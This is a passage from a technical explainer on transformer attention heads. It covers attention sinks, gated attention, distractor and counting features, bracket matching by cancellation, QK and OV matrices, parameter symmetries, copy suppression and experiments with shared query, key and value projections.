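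*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 the weight on the first token and the length of its vector both jump at around layer 2, and calls the long vector a critical precursor of the sink. But Sun and colleagues found that sinks can form without it when they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of rescaling. One variant learned another way to mark the first token. The largest number in its residual stream fell from 3,818 to 153, while the share of heads with sinks rose from 46% to 61%.

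Sinks were much more common in larger heads. They appeared in 4% of heads when each query and key had 8 numbers, and in 46% when each had 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that a larger head has room to keep the sink's key well apart from the others.

### When a sink is unavoidable

These experiments don't show whether a softmax head could output nothing another way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that it can't for one simple task. In this task, each text begins with a fixed marker, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker.

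A single attention layer can output zero by putting the weight on the marker and giving the marker a value of zero. Giving ordinary tokens values of zero wouldn't work, because a token's value is the same for every query, so the layer couldn't compute their average at the trigger. The layer also can't rely on the values cancelling out, because the tokens are random and their values generally won't cancel. Ran-Milo proves that as the model's worst error shrinks towards zero, the weight on the marker approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

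The same task needs no sink if the weights don't have to sum to 1. Ran-Milo replaces the softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the scores are negative, every weight is zero and the head returns nothing, as a dictionary lookup does when there is no match. As the theory predicts, small trained models developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

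The task is artificial, but some trained heads behave similarly. Besides the apostrophe head, Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many positions in computer code but concentrates on the first position in a Wikipedia article.

### Gates

Designers can also keep the softmax and give each head a way to turn down its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's average by a gate:

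$$z_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

$W_g$ is another learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The result then goes through $W_O$ as usual. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of where its attention weight went.

Qiu and colleagues compared variants of this idea in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token.

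| Gate | Attention weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Gates on the values | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Gates that can't go below one half | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The pattern fits the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. A gate that can't close leaves the sinks almost as strong as before. A gate on the values acts at the position being read, so it can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for another. Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token. Sun and colleagues got similar results with their own models. Gates for each head or each component eliminated the sinks with little effect on perplexity, but gates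 based only on a token's position or its initial vector didn't eliminate them.

The gated models also predict text better, and the loss of the sinks is not the only reason. Gates that left the sinks largely in place also lowered perplexity, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra nonlinear step between $W_V$ and $W_O$. The benefit was clearest on texts longer than those used in training. They took smaller models trained on texts of 32,000 tokens and stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000. On a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the stretching, the scores had been almost equal.

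If gates can replace sinks, then a model needs some way to keep a head's output small, but it doesn't have to be a sink. Barbero and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, describing sinks as necessary for learning from long contexts.

A gate is still not quite the same as a dictionary's miss, which depends on what is in the table. The head computes the gate only from the vector at the current position, without comparing the query to any key, though earlier layers may have put information about the rest of the text into that vector. A sink is closer to a miss because it takes most of the weight only when no other key scores high enough to compete with it.

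### Sinks that carry information

A position that attracts nearly all the attention may also have an ordinary value. The head then adds roughly the same vector to every position that attends to that position. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls this a broadcast. It looks the same as a silent sink in an attention map, which plots a head's attention weights.

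Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, others had values of normal length, and the head's output pointed in nearly the same direction at every position. When they set a silent sink's value to zero, the model's final vectors changed little. Giving the sink an ordinary value or removing the attention to it was disruptive, as expected if it serves to absorb weight. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the final vectors. When they added gates, the silent sinks disappeared and broadcast sinks became more common.

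These results are for image models, which have no causal mask, and language models may differ. Still, they give language researchers a reason to measure the value at a sink before concluding that a head is idle.

### Rules about what is missing

Even when a head finds a match, its output can depend on the other entries. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small with explicit rules. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for some recognisable property. The researchers then looked for rules that predict when a feature of a head's output is active.

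The simplest are skip-gram rules, which depend on two tokens with a gap between them. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. This fits the lookup picture well, with "then" as the query and "If" as the key. For a majority of features, around 100 such rules gave a good description, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from randomly chosen texts that did not activate it at all.

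Under an absence rule, a feature is active unless something else is in the text. Another first-layer feature, which seems to mark the end of a web address, is active at "com" after "://", but it is suppressed or much weaker if the address contains "twitter". The "twitter" token has a higher attention score than "://", so it draws weight away from "://", and its own effect on the feature is slightly negative.

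In softmax attention, all the entries share one denominator, so every new entry reduces the weight on the others, and one with a high score can take most of the weight. Entries in a lookup table don't affect one another this way, so adding an entry for "twitter" to a Python dictionary never changes what it returns for "://".

Friedman and colleagues call a token like "twitter" a distractor. They report in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do, counting only features with skip-gram rules. Across the whole model, they report that most skip-gram features have distractors, with a larger share in higher layers. These shares are based on the model's weights, so they show that distractors exist but don't measure how often they appear in text. In texts, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained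 the distractor. To test the distractors' effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts that activated a first-layer feature, and the activation fell further with each copy.

### Counting

Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that depend on how often a word appears. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. They give examples but don't estimate how common such features are.

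A dictionary can't count copies of a key because it stores each key only once. A plain soft lookup can't either. If the only visible tokens are copies of "games", their weights sum to 1 and their values are identical, so the output is the same for two copies as for ten. The head can count the copies only if another token, such as a sink, also receives weight. Suppose the first token has a value of zero and an exponentiated score ten times that of each "games", and all other tokens get negligible weight. If the value at "games" is 1, the head's output equals the total weight on the copies, which rises with the number of copies.

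| Copies of "games" | Weight on the first token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.50 |

A later layer can apply a threshold to this output so that it responds only to texts with, say, five or more copies. The sink is part of this calculation, and the head produces the useful result by adding up many matches without selecting any of them.

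### Matching brackets without a stack

Averaging can also solve a task that seems to require selecting one entry. Suppose a model reads properly nested round and square brackets and has to predict the next closing bracket. A programmer would normally keep the opening brackets in a list called a stack, adding each one as it appears and removing the latest whenever a bracket closes. The last item on the stack determines the only closing bracket allowed. A transformer could imitate this with a head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier studies found such heads.

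Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained many small transformers with two layers and one head per layer on this task, using brackets nested at most four deep. Each model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on texts of the length used in training. But most of the second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they varied greatly between training runs. On one test sequence, the average difference between two runs was 2.2 on the researchers' scale, compared with 2.85 for two random patterns.

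Wen and colleagues prove that the second layer can even attend equally to every position. Roughly, this works because the values at a matched pair of brackets can cancel out. In the text `[ ( ) [ ]`, for example, the first layer could mark each bracket with its type and depth. The value at an opening bracket can then be a vector for that type and depth, and the value at the matching closing bracket can be the negative of that vector.

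| Bracket | Value |
|---|---|
| `[` | + square, depth 1 |
| `(` | + round, depth 2 |
| `)` | − round, depth 2 |
| `[` | + square, depth 2 |
| `]` | − square, depth 2 |
| Sum | square, depth 1 |

Only the unmatched bracket is left. With several unmatched brackets, the feed-forward layer would use the deepest one to choose the answer. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models were more than 99% accurate.

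In a simplified setting, they also prove that perfect predictions at every length require some form of this cancellation. In the trained models, the cancellation was only partial. The models were trained on texts of fewer than 28 brackets and were less accurate on texts of 400 to 500. Their accuracy on these longer texts improved when the researchers added a training penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel. So the models hadn't fully learned the uniform solution or the stack. A researcher who searched the attention maps for a lookup would have missed what the models were doing.

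### How much weight the best matches hold

Attention is fairly concentrated in real texts, which are longer and more varied than strings of brackets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RetrievalAttention*, gave a Llama-3-8B model a prompt of 100,000 tokens and found that the 1,000 positions with the largest weights, 1% of the total, held 89% of the attention weight on average across all heads and layers. That is still many more positions than the single entry a dictionary selects.

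The figure should be read with care because the task was to retrieve a value for a given key from the prompt, which should favour concentrated attention. Sinks probably contribute a lot as well. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half of the heads give at least 80% of their weight to the first token, and weight on a sink does not indicate how well a head has matched its query.

The best positions also change from token to token. When Liu and colleagues reused the first generated token's 1,000 best positions for later tokens, the share fell from 89% to 71%.

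An approximation that reads only the best matches has to make their weights sum to 1 again. Let $r$ be the share of the original weight they held, $A$ their weighted average and $B$ the weighted average of everything left out. The true result is $rA + (1-r)B$ and the approximation returns $A$, so the error is

$$(1-r)(A - B)$$

With $r = 0.89$, this is 11% of the difference between the two averages. The approximation is good if $r$ is close to 1 or if the discarded positions would have contributed something similar. It is worst for a head that relies on many small weights, such as one that counts or balances brackets over the whole text.

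Liu and colleagues tried using the search indexes from vector databases to find the best matches without reading the whole cache. The standard ones worked poorly. One common type had to scan 30% to 50% of all the keys to find 95 of the 100 best for a query, but only 1% to 5% when the researchers searched with keys instead of queries. An index that groups similar keys together relies on a query landing among the keys it matches, but queries and keys come from different matrices and occupy different regions of the space. By a statistical measure of distance, the queries were more than ten times as far from the keys as the keys were from one another.

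This counts against the fourth claim of the lookup picture, that a match means the query and key are alike. Lieberum and colleagues found that queries in Chinchilla pointed towards the matching keys, but they had first subtracted the average query and the average key, so their finding doesn't contradict this one. Adding the same vector to every key changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so it can move the keys far from the queries without changing any attention weight.

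Liu and colleagues solved the search problem by building the index from the queries in the prompt. They linked keys that scored highly with the same query, even if the keys were not similar. With this index, the search scanned only 1% to 3% of the keys, and the model's accuracy on long-text benchmarks was close to that of full attention. An 8-billion-parameter model could handle 128,000 tokens on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, generating a token every 0.188 seconds. The method always keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it doesn't have to search for the sinks.

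### Attention weight and influence

As the three-position example showed, a position's contribution, $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Sinks are an extreme case of this. If a position has 90% of the weight but its $W_O v_j$ has length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.09. A position with 5% of the weight and a $W_O v_j$ of length 20 contributes a vector of length 1, about 11 times as long. An attention map shows only the weights, not the length or direction of the contributions. Direction matters too, because some heads make the token they attend to less likely.

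Even the size of a contribution is an unreliable measure of its influence on the model's answer. A silent sink contributes almost nothing, yet deleting it can multiply the head's output. Later layers may also cancel a large contribution or make no use of it.

Two blog posts report a small experiment in which the attention maps didn't reveal what a model was doing. *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* describes the task, in which a transformer reads a row of memory bits followed by an address and must output the bit stored there. The task needs at least two layers because the last position doesn't contain the whole address. The first layer gathers the address bits, and the second fetches the memory bit. With a small memory, the attention map showed the lookup, with almost all the weight on the right cell. With a larger memory, two layers were no longer enough. Neither a wider model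 nor longer training helped, but adding a third layer solved the problem.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* examines this deeper model. Flipping the bit at the requested address changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The model therefore behaves like a nearly perfect lookup table. But for most addresses, the attention weights at the last position were barely concentrated on the right cell, so the lookup would usually not have been visible in the attention maps.

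Activation patching recovered part of the mechanism. The author ran the model with the requested bit flipped, then restored the original residual-stream vector at one layer and position at a time to see where this also restored the original answer. Those places formed a path from the memory cell to the last position across the layers. Several heads and layers apparently carry the bit together, much as four heads shared the retrieval in Xu's secret-code model. Patching shows where the information is after each layer, but it doesn't identify the heads that moved it. Further tests refuted the author's first guess, that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and a later one, that each head handles a different share of the addresses.

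## Describing a head by two matrices instead of three vectors

Attention maps and patching results depend on the input text. A head's learned matrices are the same for every text, so they could support a more general description of the head. But the numbers in $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices together in pairs, which leaves two matrices per head and removes queries, keys and values from the description.

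### From four matrices to two

Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The product in brackets is the QK matrix, $W_{QK}$. It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and it turns any two residual-stream vectors directly into a score.

The output simplifies in a similar way. Averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first and averaging afterwards, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

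$$h_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

This second product is the OV matrix, $W_{OV}$. Multiplying it by $x_j$ gives the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its attention weight on position $j$.

Both equations are exact. A head's learned weights affect its scores only through the QK matrix. Once the attention weights are known, the learned weights affect the head's output only through the OV matrix. Where a head attends and what information it moves can therefore be studied separately.

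*Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025) quotes Elhage and colleagues' remark that queries, keys and values are "intermediate results" in computing these matrices, and proposes the terms "message" and "pattern" instead. Each position $j$ has a message, $W_{OV}x_j$, for any position that attends to it. The attending position $i$ computes a pattern, $W_{QK}^{\top}x_i$, and its score with position $j$ is the dot product of the pattern with $x_j$ itself. This description has no keys and resembles communication more than lookup.

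Programs still compute the three vectors because that takes much less memory and computation. In the original transformer, a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain 65,536 numbers, while their product contains 262,144. In a model with 8,192 numbers in the residual stream and 128 in each query, the figures are about 2 million and 67 million.

### Why the three vectors are not unique

If a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. If we multiply the first number in every query by 10 and the second by 0.1, and divide the numbers in every key by the same factors, the query becomes (10, 0.2) and the key becomes (0.3, 10). Their dot product is still 3 + 2 = 5.

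The same trick works with any invertible matrix $S$ of the right size. Replace $W_Q$ by $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(S^{-1})^{\top}W_K$. Then

$$(SW_Q)^{\top}(S^{-1})^{\top}W_K = W_Q^{\top}S^{\top}(S^{\top})^{-1}W_K = W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

so the QK matrix and all the scores stay the same. On the output side, replacing $W_V$ by $TW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OT^{-1}$ leaves the OV matrix unchanged for any invertible $T$. A head with 64 numbers per query has 4,096 numbers to choose in $S$, and almost every choice gives different queries and keys but an identical model.

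*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves the converse, that these are the only changes possible if the matrices have full rank and the heads are all different. It also covers designs in which several query heads share keys and values, where the heads in a group must also share $S$ and $T$. Under those conditions, a layer's behaviour determines the two products for each head but not the three vectors.

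This undermines the fourth claim of the lookup picture, that a match means the query and the key are alike. In the example, the change widens the angle between them from 45° to 87° but leaves the score the same. The fifth claim has a similar problem, since any meaning a researcher finds for the third number in a key may be absent from an equivalent model. The length of a value vector is also partly arbitrary, so the length of $W_{OV}x_j$ is a safer measure of whether an attention sink adds little to the head's output.

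### What rotary encoding rules out

Rotary position encoding removes much of this freedom for queries and keys. It puts a rotation $R_{j-i}$, which depends on the distance between the two positions, in the middle of the product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

As *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains, $S$ and its inverse can no longer cancel in general because the rotation separates them.

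Suppose the two numbers in each vector of the example above form one rotary pair, and the key is at a distance that turns it clockwise by 90°. The original key becomes (1, −3), and its dot product with the original query (1, 2) is −5. The rescaled key becomes (10, −0.3), and its dot product with the rescaled query (10, 0.2) is 99.94. The two dot products are equal when the distance is zero, but not at this distance.

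*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives exactly which changes to the query and key remain possible. Within each pair, one can turn both by the same angle, and multiply the query by some factor while dividing the key by it. Each pair can have its own angle and factor, so a head with 128 numbers per key has 128 free choices instead of 16,384. The angle between query and key is fixed within each pair, but the angle between the whole vectors is not, because the factors can differ. If several query heads share one set of keys, they must also share these factors. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) states this condition for the case of one factor per head.

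The rotation affects only the scores, so it doesn't restrict how the values can be transformed. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate the values, which makes a model easier to store with fewer bits per number. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged because the transformations still allowed for them are too limited to help much.

### What a head cannot see

The QK and OV matrices are large but have low rank, so they use only a few of the possible directions in the residual stream. In the original transformer, $x_j$ has 512 numbers and the key has 64, so $x_j$ can change in 448 independent directions without changing the key. The same applies to queries and values, and the head's output always lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Elhage and colleagues point out that this lets many heads share the residual stream without interfering with one another, since they can read from and write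 to different subspaces.

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) note in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* that most models still use 64 to 128 numbers per query, while the residual stream has grown from 512 numbers to 8,192 in the Llama family. The usual rule sets the number of heads to $d/r$, where $r$ is the size of a query. The original transformer followed this rule, and software libraries have since built it in.

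To find out what small heads can't do, Amsel and colleagues studied a task very close to the ideal lookup. The model receives a list of vectors of length 1 and a query vector, and must return the listed vector nearest to the query. For such vectors,

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$$

so the nearest one has the largest dot product. With hard attention, one head solves the task exactly if both its QK matrix and its OV matrix are the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. Softmax attention can come as close as desired if the QK matrix is multiplied by a large enough number. In this head, a match really does mean similarity, and the value really does come back unchanged. But the identity matrix has full rank.

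Making up for this with small heads takes many of them. Amsel and colleagues prove that, even with only two vectors in the list, a single layer needs at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ when $d$ is large. For a fixed $d$ and a very small error, the number of heads needed is exponential in $d$ when $r$ is small. Each head compares only low-dimensional projections of the vectors, but the right answer depends on all their components. The proof holds for any rule that turns those projections into attention weights, so changing the softmax or the position encoding wouldn't avoid the result.

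A second layer helps. With two vectors in the list, a random rank-1 head selects the right one slightly more than half the time, and a second layer can take a majority vote among many such heads. But Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of a fixed size can handle lists of every length. In their experiments with lists of 16 vectors, each with 64 numbers, the best low-rank model had five layers and heads of rank 32. It did no better than a one-layer model with a single full-rank head, despite having many times more attention parameters.

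These vectors point in random directions, so every component matters equally, which is unlikely to be true of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that three directions were enough for the Correct Letter heads in Chinchilla, and the hand-built addresses on a circle need only two numbers. Low rank severely limits a head that has to compare everything about two positions, but it may barely limit one that compares a few properties.

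### Reading a one-layer model from its weights

The two matrices are easiest to interpret in a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a residual-stream vector into scores for the next token, the scores at position $i$ are

$$W_U x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} a^{h}_{ij}\,W_U W^{h}_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token and can supply statistics about word pairs. The second adds up what each head brings from each position.

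In such a model, $x_j$ depends only on the token at $j$, apart from the effect of position. Elhage and colleagues can therefore calculate two tables for each head that cover the whole vocabulary. One gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token make a particular next token more likely.

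| Earlier token | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| "keep" | "in" | "mind" |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" |

The second row reflects the fact that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. The third is a side effect of tokenization. "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it but two when it starts a paragraph, so the head uses the whole-word token to complete the split version.

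The last row is a form of copying, which turned out to be what these heads mostly do. When a copying head attends to a token, the head's OV matrix makes that token more likely to appear next. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect this. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, roughly as if the tokens made one another more likely. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in one model 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones.

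The researchers don't consider this test conclusive. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, a matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1. Reading the tables directly also suggested that most heads copy, which makes the result more convincing.

### An error that follows from the split

The tables also explain a mistake. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV matrix must then raise both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". If attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to the score of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay", and the attention weight on "keep" is 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", the head has these effects:

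| Text so far | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| "keep … at" | +2.0 | +1.2 |

The head also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The current token affects only how much weight "keep" gets, so it can change the size of the effect but not the balance between the two continuations. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models but didn't measure how much the errors worsened the models' predictions. Other heads, or the word-pair term, can partly correct them.

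Someone who thought of attention as a lookup could also have predicted this error, because a stored value doesn't depend on the query that retrieves it. But the two matrices also let a researcher search a trained model's weights for specific cases.

### What becomes linear when attention is frozen

Splitting the calculation in two also lets researchers study the output while holding the attention pattern fixed. Elhage and colleagues run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again using the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. This removes the softmax from the second run, so in a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens. Researchers can then calculate each position's contribution separately, and the contributions add up exactly to those scores.

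In the earlier three-position example, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the values were 10, 20 and 60. If the weights stay fixed, raising the third value to 70 raises the average by 0.90, from 16.95 to 17.85. The increase would be the same whatever the other two values were.

But replacing the third word would normally change its key as well. If its score also rose from 0 to 1, the average would be 24.84. So a frozen pattern is useful for finding what each position contributed given where the head attended, but it can give badly wrong predictions about what would happen with different text.

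### A head that suppresses what it finds

The lookup picture's third claim is that the value comes back unchanged. Copying heads come fairly close, since attending to a word makes the model more likely to predict that word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that makes the words it attends to less likely.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It improves the model's predictions overall.

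They checked both matrices across the whole vocabulary. For the OV matrix, they calculated how the head changes token scores when it attends to each token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. For the QK matrix, they compared a query representing a prediction of each token with keys for every token. The predicted token's own key scored highest in 95.7% of cases.

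Building the query from the current token instead of a prediction gave a much weaker match. The head's query therefore represents what the model is about to output, and the head isn't simply matching the current token to other copies of it.

These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on ordinary text. They kept only its contributions from tokens that the model strongly expected to come next, and only the part of each contribution that lowered that token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, on a scale where replacing the head's entire direct effect with its average scores 0%. The result is unusually good evidence about what a head does in general, though it doesn't explain when the head acts or how strongly.

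The head's OV matrix turns "love" into evidence against "love". This reversal can't be attributed to $W_V$ or $W_O$ alone, because multiplying both by −1 moves it from one to the other and leaves the model exactly the same. So we can't defend the lookup analogy by saying that the head retrieves "love" and $W_O$ then reverses it. A description of the head has to include the OV matrix's effect as well as the position the head attends to.

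Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments. Suppose a sentence places John and Mary in a store and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads in GPT-2 small copy "John" to the output, and later heads partly suppress it. If researchers remove the copying heads, the later heads have less to suppress, so the model's answer changes less than expected. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

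In the 2024 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues report similar heads in other model families, including Llama 2. The effect was weaker in larger models, and the mechanism they found for sentences like the one about John and Mary did not appear in those models.

### Training models with shared projections

If queries, keys and values are not unique, a model may not need a separate matrix for each. Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* by training language models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens.

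| Shared matrices | Perplexity | Increase | Reduction in key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | – | – |
| Keys and values | 5.27 | 3.1% | 50% |
| Queries and keys | 5.36 | 4.9% | None |
| All three | 6.41 | 25.4% | 50% |

Sharing keys and values halves the cache because the model can use each stored key as the value too. Sharing queries and keys saves no memory, since the cache never holds old queries. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 2.5%. Kayyam and colleagues don't report a result for sharing queries and keys at that size.

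They also emphasise that the larger model's average accuracy on five standard tests barely fell, from 36.4% to 36.0%. But guessing would give about 35% on these multiple-choice tests, so even the ordinary model scored barely above chance, and the perplexity results are more informative.

The results don't show that keys and values have the same role. With shared keys and values, the two products are

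$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_K$$

and these can still be very different. An induction head, for instance, has to match on the previous token but copy the current one. It could store information about both tokens in one shared vector, with $W_Q$ using one part for matching and $W_O$ using the other for output. The roles remain separate, but they have to share the same 64 numbers.

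Sharing queries and keys restricts a head differently. The QK matrix becomes $W_K^{\top}W_K$, which is symmetric, so swapping two residual-stream vectors leaves their score unchanged, at least before any position encoding. A head that attends from verbs to their subjects would then give equally high scores from subjects to verbs. Kayyam and colleagues blame this symmetry for the larger loss. Yet elsewhere they say the causal mask already makes attention in language models one-directional, so symmetry is not a meaningful problem there. Their experiments don't show how much of the loss comes from symmetry. In image classification, where direction matters less, models with shared queries and keys did as well as ordinary ones or slightly better.

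Kayyam and colleagues offer two explanations for why sharing keys and values hurts performance so little. Either the value matrix was less important than people assumed, or the key matrix has enough capacity to serve as both. In support, they report that the key and value matrices in ordinary trained models are already similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys. But multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and adjusting $W_O$ to compensate would change this similarity without changing the model's outputs. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that keys and values carry the same information, though it may reveal something about how training proceeds.

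Sharing a matrix also removes about 7% of the model's parameters, which could explain part of the increase in perplexity. Comparing the two kinds of sharing with each other is fairer, because both remove the same number of parameters. The researchers didn't test sharing queries with values, and they used texts of at most 2,048 tokens.

Sharing keys and values within a head is a worse way to save memory than the more common method of sharing them between heads. Using one set of keys and values for all 16 heads reduced the cache by 94% and raised perplexity by only 1.5%. Giving each head its own keys and values apparently matters even less than keeping keys separate from values within a head.

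### Normalisation, position and depth

Elhage and colleagues left out normalisation, the rescaling that most models apply to each residual-stream vector before a layer. Much of it can be absorbed into the matrices, but the scaling factor depends on the entire vector. If an earlier layer adds a large component that a head doesn't use, normalisation shrinks everything the head does use. The huge components at many attention sinks are an extreme case of this.

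With rotary encoding, the QK matrix $W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K$ is different for every distance between tokens, so one table of token pairs can't describe all the scores. The gates that Qiu and colleagues placed between the average and $W_O$ cause a similar problem on the output side. If each component has its own gate, the matrix that turns $x_j$ into an output varies with the current token.

Even where the tables are exact, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding what it means to query a large database without knowing all its contents. Entries for different query tokens are also hard to compare, because adding the same number to all the scores for one query doesn't change its attention weights. A score of 8 for one query token may therefore produce less attention than a score of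 3 for another. And a head may have no effect on some pattern only because another head already handles it.

With more layers, each head's input includes the outputs of earlier heads. An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries and keys, and therefore where it attends, as in induction heads. It can also affect the later head's values, in which case the two heads act like one virtual head. The virtual head's OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their patterns. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information forward by two positions.

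The number of such combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 sequences of three. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in a small two-layer model to measure how much these combinations mattered, and found a slight effect. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. They also found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than they had first reported.

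Feed-forward layers are a greater obstacle because they are nonlinear, so researchers can't multiply through them as they do with attention heads. McDougall and colleagues handled one such layer by running every token in the vocabulary through it before applying the QK and OV matrices. This isn't possible deeper in the model, where a residual-stream vector no longer depends on a single token. The QK matrix still gives the score for any two vectors, but researchers have to work out what the vectors contain to explain that score.

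## Breaking attention scores into pairs of features

The QK matrix turns any two residual-stream vectors into an attention score, but this single number doesn't show which of the things the vectors represent were responsible for it. If researchers write each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into parts, one for each pairing of a feature at the attending position with a feature at the position it attends to.

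### The sum over pairs

Suppose the vector at the attending position $i$ contains features $f_m$ with strengths $u_m$, and the vector at position $j$ contains features $f_n$ with strengths $w_n$:

$$x_i = \sum_m u_m f_m, \qquad x_j = \sum_n w_n f_n$$

The score is bilinear. Doubling either vector doubles the score, and if either vector is a sum, the score is the sum of the scores for its parts. Multiplying out gives

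$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_m\sum_n u_m\,w_n\,c_{mn}, \qquad c_{mn} = \frac{f_m^{\top}W_{QK}f_n}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The coefficient $c_{mn}$ comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't change from text to text as the strengths do. With rotary position encoding, it also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

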